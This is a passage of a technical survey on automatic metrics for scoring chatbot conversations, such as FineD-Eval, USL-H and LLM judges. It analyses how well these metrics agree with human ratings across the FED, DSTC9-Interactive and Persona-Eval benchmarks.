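A larger exponent *d* gives more weight to the better sub-metrics. With FineD-Eval's correlations of 0.53, 0.49 and 0.36, the weights would be 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26 for *d* = 1, and 0.43, 0.37 and 0.20 for *d* = 2.

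These weights worked better than equal ones, with an average correlation on the contest's test data of 0.310 for *d* = 2 and 0.276 for a plain mean. Choosing a separate exponent for each quality in each dataset lowered the correlation to 0.296, probably because the exponents overfitted the development data. Averaging the weights over 14 datasets was presumably meant to prevent such overfitting.

*MME-CRS* also shows that it is hard to judge a sub-metric's importance by removing it, because another sub-metric can largely make up for the loss. The correlation fell from 0.310 to 0.295 without the relevance scorer and to 0.278 without the topic coherence scorer, but it fell to 0.111 without both.

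Weights like these require human-rated conversations, which FineD-Eval was designed to do without. A developer can instead set the weights by judgment. *AdaCoach* (2022) describes a program that trains customer service staff and scores their practice conversations, with 35% for fluency, 35% for consistency with a script and 30% for compliance with the service rules. Compliance has the smallest weight, but it is either 0 or 1, so one violation lowers the total by 0.30 points. Fluency would have to fall by 0.86 on its 0-to-1 scale to lower the total as much. The compliance score therefore probably does the most to separate good trainees from bad ones.

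### Counting likability only when the reply makes sense

Any weighted average lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Phy, Zhao and Aizawa (2020), in *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, argue that this is wrong for replies that make no sense, since an interesting detail is useless if it is off topic. Their metric, USL-H, scores three things between 0 and 1: whether a reply is understandable (*U*), whether it is sensible in context (*S*) and whether it has some further likable quality (*L*), such as specific detail. The combined score is

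α₁*U* + α₂*S* + α₃*S* × *L*,

where the α weights add up to 1. Because the formula multiplies *L* by *S*, likability counts only as far as the reply makes sense. An earlier version multiplied the last two terms by *U* as well, but then one mistake by the understandability scorer could wipe out everything else.

With equal weights, a flat average gives 0.67 to an off-topic reply full of detail (*U* = 1, *S* = 0.1, *L* = 0.9) and 0.70 to a relevant but plain one (*U* = 1, *S* = 0.9, *L* = 0.2), almost a tie. With the same weights, the hierarchy gives them 0.40 and 0.69.

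Human ratings support the idea. Phy and colleagues had four volunteers judge 250 replies, and among replies that made no sense, the volunteers' overall scores were almost the same with or without specific detail. It is less clear that the hierarchy improves the metric. Its Pearson correlation with the overall scores was 0.70 using regression weights, against 0.69 for the sensibleness scorer alone, a difference too small to trust with 250 replies. The clearest result is that flat averages did worse than the sensibleness scorer alone, at 0.63 with equal weights and 0.53 with regression weights.

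The hierarchy also lets a developer replace the likable quality. A food-ordering chatbot needs specific replies, while a companion chatbot might need empathetic ones. Phy and colleagues swapped the specificity scorer for an empathy scorer and had each version pick the best of 100 replies to each of 50 messages. Crowdworkers looking for sensible, understanding replies preferred the empathy version's pick 30 times and the specificity version's 4 times, with 16 ties. They also preferred the empathy version's picks to those of BERT-RUBER, an older metric that only checks whether a reply fits, by 19 to 17.

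### When combining hurts

On Persona-Eval, the benchmark made from See and colleagues' ratings, FineD-Eval's coherence sub-metric alone does better than either combined version. Its correlation with the human ratings averages 0.223 over seven qualities, compared with 0.202 for the ensemble and 0.190 for the multitask model. The gap is widest for how well the chatbot listened (0.297 against 0.225). The ensemble is better only for interestingness and enjoyment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other qualities mostly concern coherence, so the likability and topic depth scores add mostly noise.

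The averaging formula shows when to expect this. For two scores with equal spread, adding score *b* to score *a* raises the correlation only if

*r_b* > *r_a* × (√(2 + 2ρ) − 1).

If the coherence and likability scores correlate at 0.38, as the FED results imply, adding the likability score helps only if it is at least 66% as accurate as the coherence score. On Persona-Eval, the likability score's accuracy averages 0.145, which is 65% of the coherence score's 0.223, and adding it lowers the average slightly to 0.214. The topic depth score needs to be about 51% as accurate as the coherence score. It is only 20% as accurate on Persona-Eval, where it averages 0.045, but 68% as accurate for overall impression on the FED dataset.

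Applying this rule requires human ratings of the same kind of conversation, because a sub-metric's accuracy varies so much between benchmarks. A developer without such ratings can still compare the scores with one another, and Yeh and colleagues suggest that similarity between metrics' outputs may help developers decide which metrics to combine. According to the formula, combining equally accurate scores improves accuracy most when the scores are least alike.

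Yeh and colleagues also averaged all the metrics they had tested on single replies. On two of the datasets, this simple average had Spearman correlations of 0.47 and 0.53 with human ratings, slightly higher than the best single metric on each. On a third, where most of the metrics were nearly useless, its correlation was 0.15, compared with 0.36 for DEB alone.

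## Testing the scores against human ratings

Zhang and colleagues compared FineD-Eval with six earlier metrics on three human-rated benchmarks, using Spearman correlations for nearly every question the raters answered.

| | FED dataset | DSTC9-Interactive | Persona-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 125 | 2,200 | 3,316 |
| Utterances per conversation | 13 | 28 | 16 |
| Words per conversation | 114 | 241 | 91 |
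| Conversation partners | Mitsuku, Meena, humans | 11 chatbots | 28 versions of a chatbot, humans |
| Raters per conversation | 5 outsiders | 3 outsiders | 1, the person who chatted |
| Agreement among raters | 0.77 to 0.84 (consistency 0.56) | 0.56 to 0.59 | Unknown |
| Questions | 11 | The same 11 | 8 |

DSTC9-Interactive comes from a competition for chatbot builders. Gunasekara, Kim and colleagues, in *Overview of the Ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge*, explain how they collected it. They spent $2,500 on Facebook advertisements to bring people to a website where they could chat with nine competition entries and two baseline chatbots. Nobody paid these users, who could leave whenever they liked. After removing offensive conversations, the organisers had 4,651 left, of which 2,960 were at least four turns long. Crowdworkers then rated 200 for each chatbot. (Zhang and colleagues count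 ten chatbots and Yeh and colleagues twenty, but eleven chatbots with 200 conversations each give exactly 2,200.)

Persona-Eval reuses the ratings from See and colleagues' experiment, in which people rated only their own conversations. Each conversation therefore has one rating, with no second rating to check it against.

### From 0.6 to 0.2

The table shows each metric's average correlation over eight human ratings on the first two benchmarks and seven on Persona-Eval. USL-H and D-score rate single replies, so Zhang and colleagues averaged their scores over all the chatbot's replies. (For USL-H on the FED dataset they print an average of 0.23, but the eight correlations average 0.25.)

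| Metric | Scores | FED dataset | DSTC9-Interactive | Persona-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USL-H | Replies | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| D-score | Replies | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| DynaEval | Conversations | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| DEAM | Conversations | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| FineD-Eval, ensemble | Conversations | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| FineD-Eval, multitask | Conversations | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

FineD-Eval beats the earlier metrics on all three benchmarks, but its correlations with human ratings are about two thirds lower on the other two than on the FED dataset. For overall impression, the ensemble's correlation drops from 0.655 on FED to 0.229 on DSTC9-Interactive. DynaEval's drops proportionally the most, from 0.40 to almost zero.

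The advantage of scoring whole conversations also shrinks outside the FED dataset. On FED, DynaEval and DEAM are far ahead of the metrics that score replies. On DSTC9-Interactive, two of those reply metrics, USL-H and D-score, are level with DEAM, and on Persona-Eval, D-score is ahead of it. Zhang and colleagues think this is because USL-H and D-score each combine several scorers. Both FineD-Eval variants do too, so their better results on these two benchmarks may come as much from combining scores as from scoring the whole conversation.

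Zhang and colleagues report that the ensemble improves on the best earlier metric by around 16% on average. This figure is the mean of three relative gains, and the best earlier metric differs from benchmark to benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best earlier metric | Its correlation | Ensemble | Relative gain | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FED dataset | DEAM | 0.539 | 0.603 | 11.8% | 68.8% to 71.3% |
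| DSTC9-Interactive | USL-H | 0.177 | 0.197 | 11.3% | 55.9% to 56.6% |
| Persona-Eval | D-score | 0.162 | 0.202 | 24.9% | 55.4% to 56.8% |

The arithmetic is correct, since (11.8 + 11.3 + 24.9) / 3 = 16.0. The benchmark with the lowest starting score has the largest relative gain, because a difference of 0.04 there is a 25% increase. The last column again assumes a joint normal distribution. On DSTC9-Interactive, the gain is less than one extra pair in a hundred.

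### Do long conversations explain the fall?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low correlations on DSTC9-Interactive to longer conversations and noisier ratings. Metrics built on models such as RoBERTa, they say, have to cut off some of the conversations.

RoBERTa's limit of 512 tokens can't matter much for the average conversation, which has 28.13 utterances of 8.58 words, or about 241 words. The limit is roughly 380 words, so a conversation has to be about one and a half times the average length before any of its text is cut off. Ghazarian and colleagues give an average length of 318 for DSTC9-Interactive, which must be in tokens, and 168 for the FED dataset.

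By a rough calculation, the cutting would have to turn almost two thirds of the scores into random numbers to lower the correlation from 0.655 to 0.23, since the correlation would fall in proportion to the share of random scores. If a fifth of the scores were random, the correlation would still be 0.52. This explanation fits Persona-Eval even less well, because its conversations are shorter than those in the FED dataset (91 words against 114) and the correlations are just as low.

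Long conversations can also hurt FineD-Eval's scores even when they fit within the model's input limit, since it trained on pieces of fewer than ten utterances. Yeh and colleagues grouped replies by the length of the conversation before them, and many metrics did worse as it grew. Three metrics based on GPT-2 or its relatives did better, and a few others hardly changed. Ma and colleagues blame long conversations and unfamiliar subject matter for the weak results of all the metrics they tried on DSTC9-Interactive, including their own. But Ghazarian and colleagues trained DEAM partly on conversations averaging 530 tokens, longer than those in DSTC9-Interactive, and its correlation with overall impression still fell from 0.55 to 0.20. Unfamiliar length may explain part of FineD-Eval's problem, but probably not most of it.

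### How much noise in the ratings can explain

When raters disagree, their average is a noisy measure of quality, so even a perfect metric can't correlate with it at 1. The highest correlation we could expect is called the noise ceiling. In the DynaEval paper, Zhang and colleagues used the agreement among raters as this ceiling, which is too low because a metric is compared with the average of several raters, and that average is less noisy than one rater's scores.

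If two individual raters correlate at *c*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*R* = *k* × *c* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*),

and the noise ceiling is the square root of *R*. DSTC9-Interactive has three raters per conversation and an agreement of about 0.57. What follows from that depends on how the researchers calculated the agreement.

If 0.57 is the correlation between two raters, then *R* = 3 × 0.57 / (1 + 2 × 0.57) = 0.80, and the ceiling is 0.89.

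If 0.57 is the correlation between one rater and the average of the other two, it equals *c* / √((1 + *c*) / 2), where *c* is the correlation between two individual raters. Solving for *c* gives 0.49. The reliability of the three-rater average is then *R* = 3 × 0.49 / (1 + 2 × 0.49) = 0.74, and the ceiling is √0.74 = 0.86.

On either reading, noise explains only a small part of the fall in correlation. The same calculation for the FED dataset, which has five raters and an agreement of 0.83, gives a ceiling of 0.97 or 0.98. If noise were the only difference between the two benchmarks, the ensemble's correlation on DSTC9-Interactive would be about 0.655 × 0.87 / 0.97 = 0.59, but it is 0.23.

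Mehri and Eskenazi may have compared each rating with an average that included the rating itself. With three raters, this gives a correlation of √((1 + 2*c*) / 3), where *c* is the correlation between any two raters, so the result is 0.577 even when the raters' scores are unrelated. The agreement figures for the eleven questions of DSTC9-Interactive all lie between 0.562 and 0.585, while those for the FED dataset range from 0.56 to 0.84. If Zhang and colleagues used this method for DSTC9-Interactive, three people answering at random would produce similar figures, and noise could explain almost all of the reported agreement.

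The ratings can't be pure noise, however. A correlation of 0.23 over 2,200 conversations is far too high to be chance, and the chatbots' average ratings for overall impression differ more than they would if people had answered at random. Each average is based on 600 ratings, so if single ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, chance alone would give the averages a standard deviation of only 0.04, but it is 0.17. A ceiling of 0.86 to 0.89 is therefore more plausible than one near zero, but we would need the individual ratings to be sure.

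Persona-Eval has one rater per conversation, so the highest correlation a metric can be expected to reach with its ratings is the square root of *c*, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same conversation. The value of *c* is unknown. If it were 0.49, the ceiling would be 0.70, and a metric as good as FineD-Eval is on the FED dataset should reach about 0.47. For rater noise alone to lower that to 0.20, *c* would have to be only about 0.09.

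Researchers can replace unreliable or missing human ratings with ratings from a language model. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) used six sets of rated conversations but kept the human ratings only for the FED dataset. For the other five, which include 500 conversations from See and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 rated every conversation five times. Its five ratings generally correlated above 0.65, which shows that GPT-4 is fairly consistent, but not that people would agree with it. Results on these five sets therefore measure a metric's agreement with GPT-4, while the other results in this section measure agreement with people.

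### Telling the chatbots apart

A benchmark that mixes very different conversation partners is easier for a metric. The FED dataset mixes humans, a strong chatbot and a weak one (Mitsuku), whose average ratings for overall impression are 4.60, 4.11 and 3.10. A metric can correlate highly with these ratings just by distinguishing the three groups, even if it can't distinguish a good Mitsuku conversation from a bad one.

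In this invented example, two chatbots have three conversations each.

| Conversation | Chatbot | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weak | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| B | Weak | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| C | Weak | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| D | Strong | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| E | Strong | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| F | Strong | 5.0 | 0.7 |

The metric ranks each chatbot's conversations in the reverse of the human order, so the correlation within each chatbot is −1. Over all six conversations, the squared rank differences add up to 16, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 16 / (6 × 35) = 0.54. Someone who saw only this figure might think the metric scored conversations fairly well.

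For ordinary (Pearson) correlations, the overall figure splits exactly into a part between systems and a part within them:

*r* = *h* × *m* × *r*(between) + √(1 − *h*²) × √(1 − *m*²) × *r*(within).

Here *h*² is the share of the variance in the human ratings that comes from differences between the systems' averages, and *m*² is the same share for the metric's scores. The correlation between systems mostly determines the result when *h* and *m* are large, but when they are small, the result depends mainly on how well the metric scores individual conversations.

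To see how much this matters, suppose a metric recognises the system and gives each of its conversations the system's average human rating. Its *m* and *r*(between) are both 1, so its overall correlation is *h*. We can estimate *h* from the published averages and an assumption about how much ratings vary within a system.

| | FED dataset | DSTC9-Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the systems' average ratings | 0.63 | 0.17 |
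| Correlation if ratings vary by 0.5 within a system | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Correlation if ratings vary by 0.7 within a system | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Correlation if ratings vary by 1.0 within a system | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| FineD-Eval ensemble, actual correlation | 0.655 | 0.229 |

A metric based only on which system produced a conversation would do about as well as FineD-Eval on both benchmarks. The close match at 0.7 is partly luck, since the true spread within systems may differ, and it does not prove that FineD-Eval only distinguishes between systems. Its scores probably separate systems imperfectly and also reflect the quality of individual conversations to some degree. But the same modest skill can produce 0.65 on one benchmark and 0.23 on the other, even when conversation length and rating quality are the same.

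If much of FineD-Eval's result on the FED dataset comes from telling the three partners apart, it should correlate with nearly any quality on which they differ, including those it was not built to score. This holds for three qualities that no sub-metric targets. On FED, the ensemble's correlation is 0.48 for consistency, 0.45 for inquisitiveness and 0.51 for error recovery. On DSTC9-Interactive, the correlations for the same qualities are between 0.12 and 0.16.

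The mix may also explain why metrics that score replies do so badly on the FED dataset. People rated Meena's single replies above the humans' but preferred the humans' whole conversations, and they rated Mitsuku's replies almost as highly as the humans' (3.81 against 3.85). Even a metric that matched people's ratings of replies perfectly would, when its scores were averaged over each conversation, tend to put Meena first and the humans nearly level with Mitsuku.

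The opposite happens when researchers average the scores of each chatbot's conversations and compare chatbots instead. Yeh and colleagues report both kinds of correlation on DSTC9-Interactive.

| Metric | Single conversations | Averages per chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| FlowScore | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| USL-H | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| DynaEval | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| PredictiveEngage | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| FED metric | 0.12 | 0.39 |

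Averaging over 200 conversations cuts the random error in a chatbot's score by a factor of about 14, so scores that are only weakly informative for single conversations can still rank chatbots clearly. Prompted language models show the same pattern. In *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2023) report a correlation with human ratings of 0.655 on the FED dataset, the same as the ensemble's. On DSTC9-Interactive, they report only 0.274 for single conversations but 0.980 for the chatbots' averages.

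These high figures rest on only eleven chatbots. With eleven pairs of averages, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.23 to 0.92. Gunasekara and colleagues found that the average number of turns in a chatbot's conversations, a simpler measure than any of the metrics, correlated with its human ranking at 0.94, because people kept talking to the better chatbots. The FED metric, which the organisers used in the competition, reached 0.49.

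### The same metric in different hands

A metric's results also vary with who runs it. For USL-H and overall impression, Zhang and colleagues get 0.24 on the FED dataset and 0.20 on DSTC9-Interactive, while Yeh and colleagues get 0.15 and 0.11. The two papers may have prepared the conversations or averaged the reply scores differently. The gap of 0.09 on DSTC9-Interactive is about three times the ensemble's lead over USL-H there.

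Retraining a metric can weaken its agreement with human ratings even more. DynaEval's correlation with overall impression on the FED dataset was 0.48 in the original paper and 0.55 in Yeh and colleagues' test. When Ghazarian and colleagues retrained it on the conversations used to train DEAM, the correlation was −0.40, so it tended to give higher scores to conversations that people rated lower. The researchers suggest that they used too few damaged conversations for each good one (the original paper used 20 for each kind of damage). Another version, trained on conversations about feelings, had a correlation of 0.10.

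Yeh and colleagues compared 23 metrics across 10 datasets, and most of the metrics did best on the data their own developers had used. GRADE, which scores single replies, had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings on one set of replies from its own paper and 0.22 on a set from another group. FlowScore was the best metric on the DSTC9-Interactive conversations, but its correlation on those of the FED dataset was close to zero (−0.003). According to Yeh and colleagues, developers may tune a metric to a particular dataset or choose a design that happens to suit it. Mehri and colleagues note that in a later contest with nine teams, metrics did worse on the test data than on the development data.

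FineD-Eval has a mild form of this problem. Zhang and colleagues never trained it on the FED ratings, but they used those ratings to choose its three dimensions, partly by how strongly each one correlated with overall impression. FED is therefore not a fully independent test of FineD-Eval, and the other two benchmarks are fairer. The effect is probably small compared with that of the mixed systems, because DEAM falls almost as steeply and its dimensions were not chosen this way.

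### What a sound test would include

With only 125 conversations, the FED correlations are uncertain. The usual way to get a 95% confidence interval for a correlation *r* is to convert it to

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

add and subtract 1.96 / √(*n* − 3), and convert the two results back. For *r* = 0.65 and *n* = 125, *z* is 0.775 and the margin is 0.177. This gives limits of 0.598 and 0.953, which convert to correlations of 0.54 and 0.74. For a rank correlation, the interval should be slightly wider, at about 0.52 to 0.75. On DSTC9-Interactive, 0.23 has an interval of 0.19 to 0.27, so chance cannot explain the gap between the two benchmarks.

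Chance can explain some of the gaps between metrics. On the FED dataset, the ensemble's correlation with overall impression is 0.655 and DEAM's is 0.547. Whether that difference is significant depends on how strongly the two metrics' scores correlate with each other. If they correlate at 0.5, a standard test gives a *p*-value of about 0.11, and if they correlate at 0.7, about 0.04. On DSTC9-Interactive, the ensemble's correlation with overall impression is 0.229 and D-score's is 0.207, and the same test finds no significant difference at either correlation.

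A developer who wants to know whether a metric can judge conversations, and not just recognise chatbots, could test it as follows:

1. Choose several benchmarks, including at least one that played no part in designing the metric and one with chatbots similar to those it will score.
2. Compute the correlation separately for each chatbot's conversations and average the results, weighted by the number of conversations. Report the correlation between the chatbots' averages as a separate figure, along with the number of chatbots.
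3. Draw random samples of conversations with replacement, a few thousand times, and recompute every correlation. The middle 95% of the results is a confidence interval. Do the same for the difference between two metrics, using the same samples for both.
4. Score every conversation by its number of utterances and test this "metric" in the same way. Repeat the test with the number of words.
5. Estimate the noise ceiling from the individual ratings, and publish them so that others can check it.

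The baseline in step 4 matters most when users decide when to stop, as in DSTC9-Interactive. A metric could do well there by responding to length, and its scores add nothing for ranking those conversations unless it clearly beats a simple count. See and colleagues fixed the number of turns, so length should be much less useful on Persona-Eval.

The FED dataset is too small for step 2. It has 40 conversations with Meena, so a correlation of 0.3 would have a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.56, and the test could hardly distinguish a useful metric from a useless one. DSTC9-Interactive has 200 conversations for each of its eleven chatbots, and the interval for all of them together would be about 0.26 to 0.34.

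## Asking a language model for the scores

FineD-Eval's sub-metrics learn from constructed examples what a good conversation looks like. A large language model has already been trained on many conversations, so researchers can try asking it directly for scores. They now usually do this by prompting a chat model to act as a judge, but the idea predates models that follow instructions.

### A model that plays the user

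Mehri and Eskenazi published the FED metric in 2020, in the same paper as the FED dataset. The metric uses DialoGPT, a model that learned to write replies from 147 million exchanges on Reddit. Given a conversation, it computes how likely DialoGPT would be to respond, as the user, with remarks that the researchers wrote in advance, such as "Wow! Very interesting" or "That's really boring".

Each quality has its own positive follow-ups *p* and negative follow-ups *n*. The score of a conversation *c* is

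score(*c*) = Σ log P(*pᵢ* | *c*) − Σ log P(*nⱼ* | *c*),

where P(*p* | *c*) is the probability that DialoGPT assigns to *p* as the next message. If a quality has one follow-up of each kind, with log-probabilities of −12 and −14, the score is 2, which means that the positive remark is e², or about seven, times as likely as the negative one. The score for overall impression is the average of the scores for the separate qualities.

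Each quality has up to four positive follow-ups and between one and four negative ones. Mehri and Eskenazi found the negative ones more informative, since users may well complain that a reply is off topic but rarely remark that it is on topic. However, lists of unequal length can distort the score, which is the positive sum minus the negative sum. For example, if a quality has one positive follow-up and three negative ones, and a conversation ends in a way that makes any comment on it unlikely, all four log-probabilities might fall by 1. The positive sum would then fall by 1 and the negative sum by 3, raising the score by 2 although the conversation is no better.

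The table gives the range of Spearman correlations with human ratings for four versions of DialoGPT on the FED dataset, next to the result for FineD-Eval's ensemble.

| Human rating | FED metric | FineD-Eval ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Topic depth | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coherence | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Likability | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Consistency | 0.01 to 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Overall impression | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.66 |

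The result for topic depth is impressive for a model that had no training for the task. The correlations for consistency are too low to distinguish from chance with 124 conversations. Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the difference to DialoGPT's training data from Reddit, where posts vary a lot in how interesting they are and people comment on it. But many people take part in a Reddit thread, so hardly anyone points out that a poster has contradicted an earlier comment, and DialoGPT had little chance to learn such complaints.

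### A number, or a yes or no

Models that follow instructions can be asked for a rating directly, which makes the invented remarks unnecessary. *LLM-EVAL* (Lin and Chen, 2023) does this with a single prompt containing the conversation and a format that names every dimension and its score range, either 0 to 5 with one decimal place or whole numbers from 0 to 100. The model fills in all the scores at once.

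With Claude 1.3 as the judge and the 0-to-5 scale, the overall score had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with human ratings of overall impression on the FED dataset, compared with 0.66 for FineD-Eval's ensemble. On DSTC9-Interactive the correlations fell to 0.17 for Claude and 0.23 for the ensemble, so using a much larger model did not prevent the drop. Lin and Chen asked for eleven scores per conversation but compared only the overall one with human ratings, so their results don't show whether the separate scores for coherence or topic depth agree with people's judgments.

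The other method is to ask a yes-or-no question and look at the probabilities of the two answers. In their 2023 study of 30 models, Zhang and colleagues used it for the open-source models, which did not always follow the instruction to give ratings. The score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

Here is how it might work for the conversation about Lisbon, with invented probabilities.

| Question | "Yes" | "No" | Anything else | Score |
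|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the overall flow of the conversation coherent?" | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.75 |
| "Is the conversation engaging?" | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10 |

Dividing by the sum removes the effect of other first words, such as "The", whose probability has little to do with quality. A second conversation with probabilities of 0.60 for "Yes" and 0.30 for "No" on coherence would score 0.67, lower than the Lisbon conversation, even though "Yes" is more probable for it than for the Lisbon conversation.

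The method is closely related to the FED metric. If "Yes" were the only positive follow-up and "No" the only negative one, the FED formula would give log(0.42 / 0.14) = 1.10 for coherence, which the sigmoid function turns into 0.75. Both formulas would then rank any set of conversations identically. The difference is that the model answers a question about the conversation, whereas in FED it has to imitate a user commenting on it.

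Comparing probabilities gives finely graded scores, while a judge that rates from 1 to 5 gives many conversations the same score. But each dimension needs its own question, and the model's provider must reveal the probabilities. The providers of the proprietary models did not reveal them at the time, so Zhang and colleagues asked those models for ratings five times and averaged the answers.

### GPT-4 and the raters of the FED dataset

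The study tested 28 open-source models and two proprietary ones, ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2, on six sets of single replies and six sets of conversations. The researchers also tested GPT-4, but only against human ratings, so the only whole conversations it scored were the 125 in the FED dataset. The table shows Pearson correlations with the human ratings. Tulu is an open-source model with 13 billion parameters.

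| Judge | Coherence | Engagingness | Informativeness | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Tulu | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

(The FED workers did not answer a question about how engaging a whole conversation was, so the second column presumably uses their likability ratings.)

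GPT-4 does clearly better on coherence than FineD-Eval's ensemble, which reached 0.58. On diversity, GPT-4 and FineD-Eval's sub-metric trained only on entailment both reached 0.53.

However, the figures for FineD-Eval are Spearman correlations. Pearson correlations use the scores themselves rather than their ranks, so a few extreme conversations can dominate the result. Suppose people rate five conversations 1, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3, and a judge gives them 1, 4.3, 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0. The judge spots the terrible conversation but ranks the other four backwards. Its Pearson correlation is 0.99, while its Spearman correlation is 0. On the FED dataset the difference seems to be small, since LLM-Eval's overall score has a Pearson correlation of 0.68 and a Spearman correlation of 0.71. GPT-4's lead of 0.18 on coherence is therefore probably real, but a lead of 0.03 or 0.04 between a Pearson and a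 Spearman figure is too small to show which method is better.

### When the reference is GPT-4

The study's main comparison of the 30 models averages over all six sets of conversations. GPT-4 rated five of them, so the comparison mostly measures agreement with GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues replaced the human ratings with GPT-4's where each conversation had only one rater or where the raters agreed poorly. One of the five sets is part of DSTC9-Interactive, so the study does not report how well GPT-4 agrees with people on that set.

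ChatGPT's average for coherence is 0.72 over the six sets and 0.65 on the FED dataset, which implies about 0.74 on the other five. It agrees more closely with GPT-4's coherence ratings on those five sets than with people's ratings on the FED dataset, although the conversations differ too. For diversity, the same calculation gives 0.51 on the five sets, slightly less than on the FED dataset, so the GPT-4 ratings did not raise every average.

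Many of the open-source models also learned from text written by proprietary models, and Tulu's training data includes GPT-4 output. Such a model may agree with GPT-4 partly because it imitates it. To check whether GPT-4 could stand in for people, the researchers ranked their judges on the FED dataset by agreement with people and again by agreement with GPT-4. The two rankings correlated above 0.85 for every dimension of whole conversations. This supports using GPT-4 to put the judges in a rough order, but they ranged from almost useless models to ChatGPT, and any reasonable reference would separate those. The check therefore provides little evidence that GPT-4 can correctly rank judges of similar quality.

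A large gap between two models' averages is easier to trust than a small one. For example, LLaMA-7B, which had no instruction training, averaged 0.16 over the five dimensions, while Alpaca-7B, the same model after instruction training, averaged 0.53.

Zhang and colleagues also compared asking a judge for an overall rating with averaging its ratings for coherence, engagingness, informativeness and diversity.

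| Judge | Asked for overall | Average of four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Chimera | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Baize | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Tulu | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| WizardLM | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Averaging helps two of the six a lot and the others hardly at all. The researchers point out that Tulu, PaLM 2 and ChatGPT give very similar scores to different dimensions, so averaging cancels little independent error. According to the formula used earlier for FineD-Eval, averaging two equally accurate scores raises their correlation with the ratings by only 3% if the scores correlate with each other at 0.9, and by 27% if they correlate at 0.24, the estimate for FineD-Eval's sub-metrics.

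The comparison may favour averaging, because GPT-4 gave its four dimension ratings and then its overall rating in one answer, so the earlier ratings could influence the overall one. People who judge a conversation as a whole may weigh other things.

Averaging the scores of the three best open-source models for each dimension also did about as well as ChatGPT (0.643 against 0.644 on average).

### Deliberately damaged conversations

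A judge whose scores correlate well may still fail to detect particular faults. Zhang and colleagues therefore damaged conversations in several ways, 200 for each kind of damage, and counted how often a judge scored the original higher than the damaged version by more than a set margin of 0.1 or 0.2. The table shows the share of cases in which it did.

| Damage | Dimension scored | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
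|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utterances shuffled | Coherence | 54% | 44% | 16% |
| Utterances replaced | Coherence | 73% | 49% | 8% |
| Self-contradiction added | Engagingness | 8% | 37% | 54% |
| Utterances duplicated | Engagingness | 10% | 23% | 67% |
| Content removed | Informativeness | 4% | 36% | 23% |

ChatGPT had the best average correlation of the 30 models, but it passed only 8% of the tests in which a speaker contradicted themselves. It passed far more of the tests with crude damage to coherence. Perhaps it detected the contradictions but didn't rate the conversations as less engaging because of them, which would be a defensible reading of the question. Its failures on the tests that removed content are harder to defend, because the question there was about informativeness.

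The shuffling and replacement tests are hard to interpret because the original conversation has to outscore the altered one by a margin. WizardLM passed none of them, although its coherence scores correlated at 0.57 with the reference ratings. A model that gives an intact conversation 0.95 and the shuffled version 0.80 has ranked them correctly but fails if the margin is 0.2. A judge whose scores are bunched together therefore does badly however well it ranks the conversations. Counting how often the original scored higher by any amount would have separated ranking errors from scores that were too close together.

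### Agreement that depends on the question

More recent judges are much stronger than ChatGPT was in 2023, but how well they agree with people still depends heavily on the dimension. The clearest example is *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which six language models generated conversations between a therapist and a client in the style of motivational interviewing, which helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts in clinical psychology rated 120 of the conversations on six dimensions, and so did two models, GPT-5 Nano and GLM-5. These are the Spearman correlations between the models' ratings and the experts' ratings.

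| Dimension | GPT-5 Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Depth | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Adherence to the method | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Empathy | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Naturalness | 0.04 | 0.22 |

With 120 conversations, a correlation of 0.10 could easily be chance. The low figure for adherence can't be due to careless experts, because they agreed closely on that dimension (a weighted kappa of 0.79). Coherence is usually one of the easier qualities for a judge, so its poor result here is odd. One reason is probably that the judges found almost everything coherent. GLM-5 gave GPT-5 Nano's conversations an average of 4.93 out of 5 for coherence and 4.98 for empathy, which leaves hardly any differences to compare with the experts' ratings.

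One session shows what the judges missed. The client keeps describing a breathing exercise, and the therapist keeps answering "That sounds like a solid plan" or a close variant before ending abruptly. The experts gave the session 1 for naturalness and 2 for everything else, while GPT-5 Nano gave it 4 for depth and 5 for everything else. Each reply is polite and fits the message before it, so no single reply is at fault.

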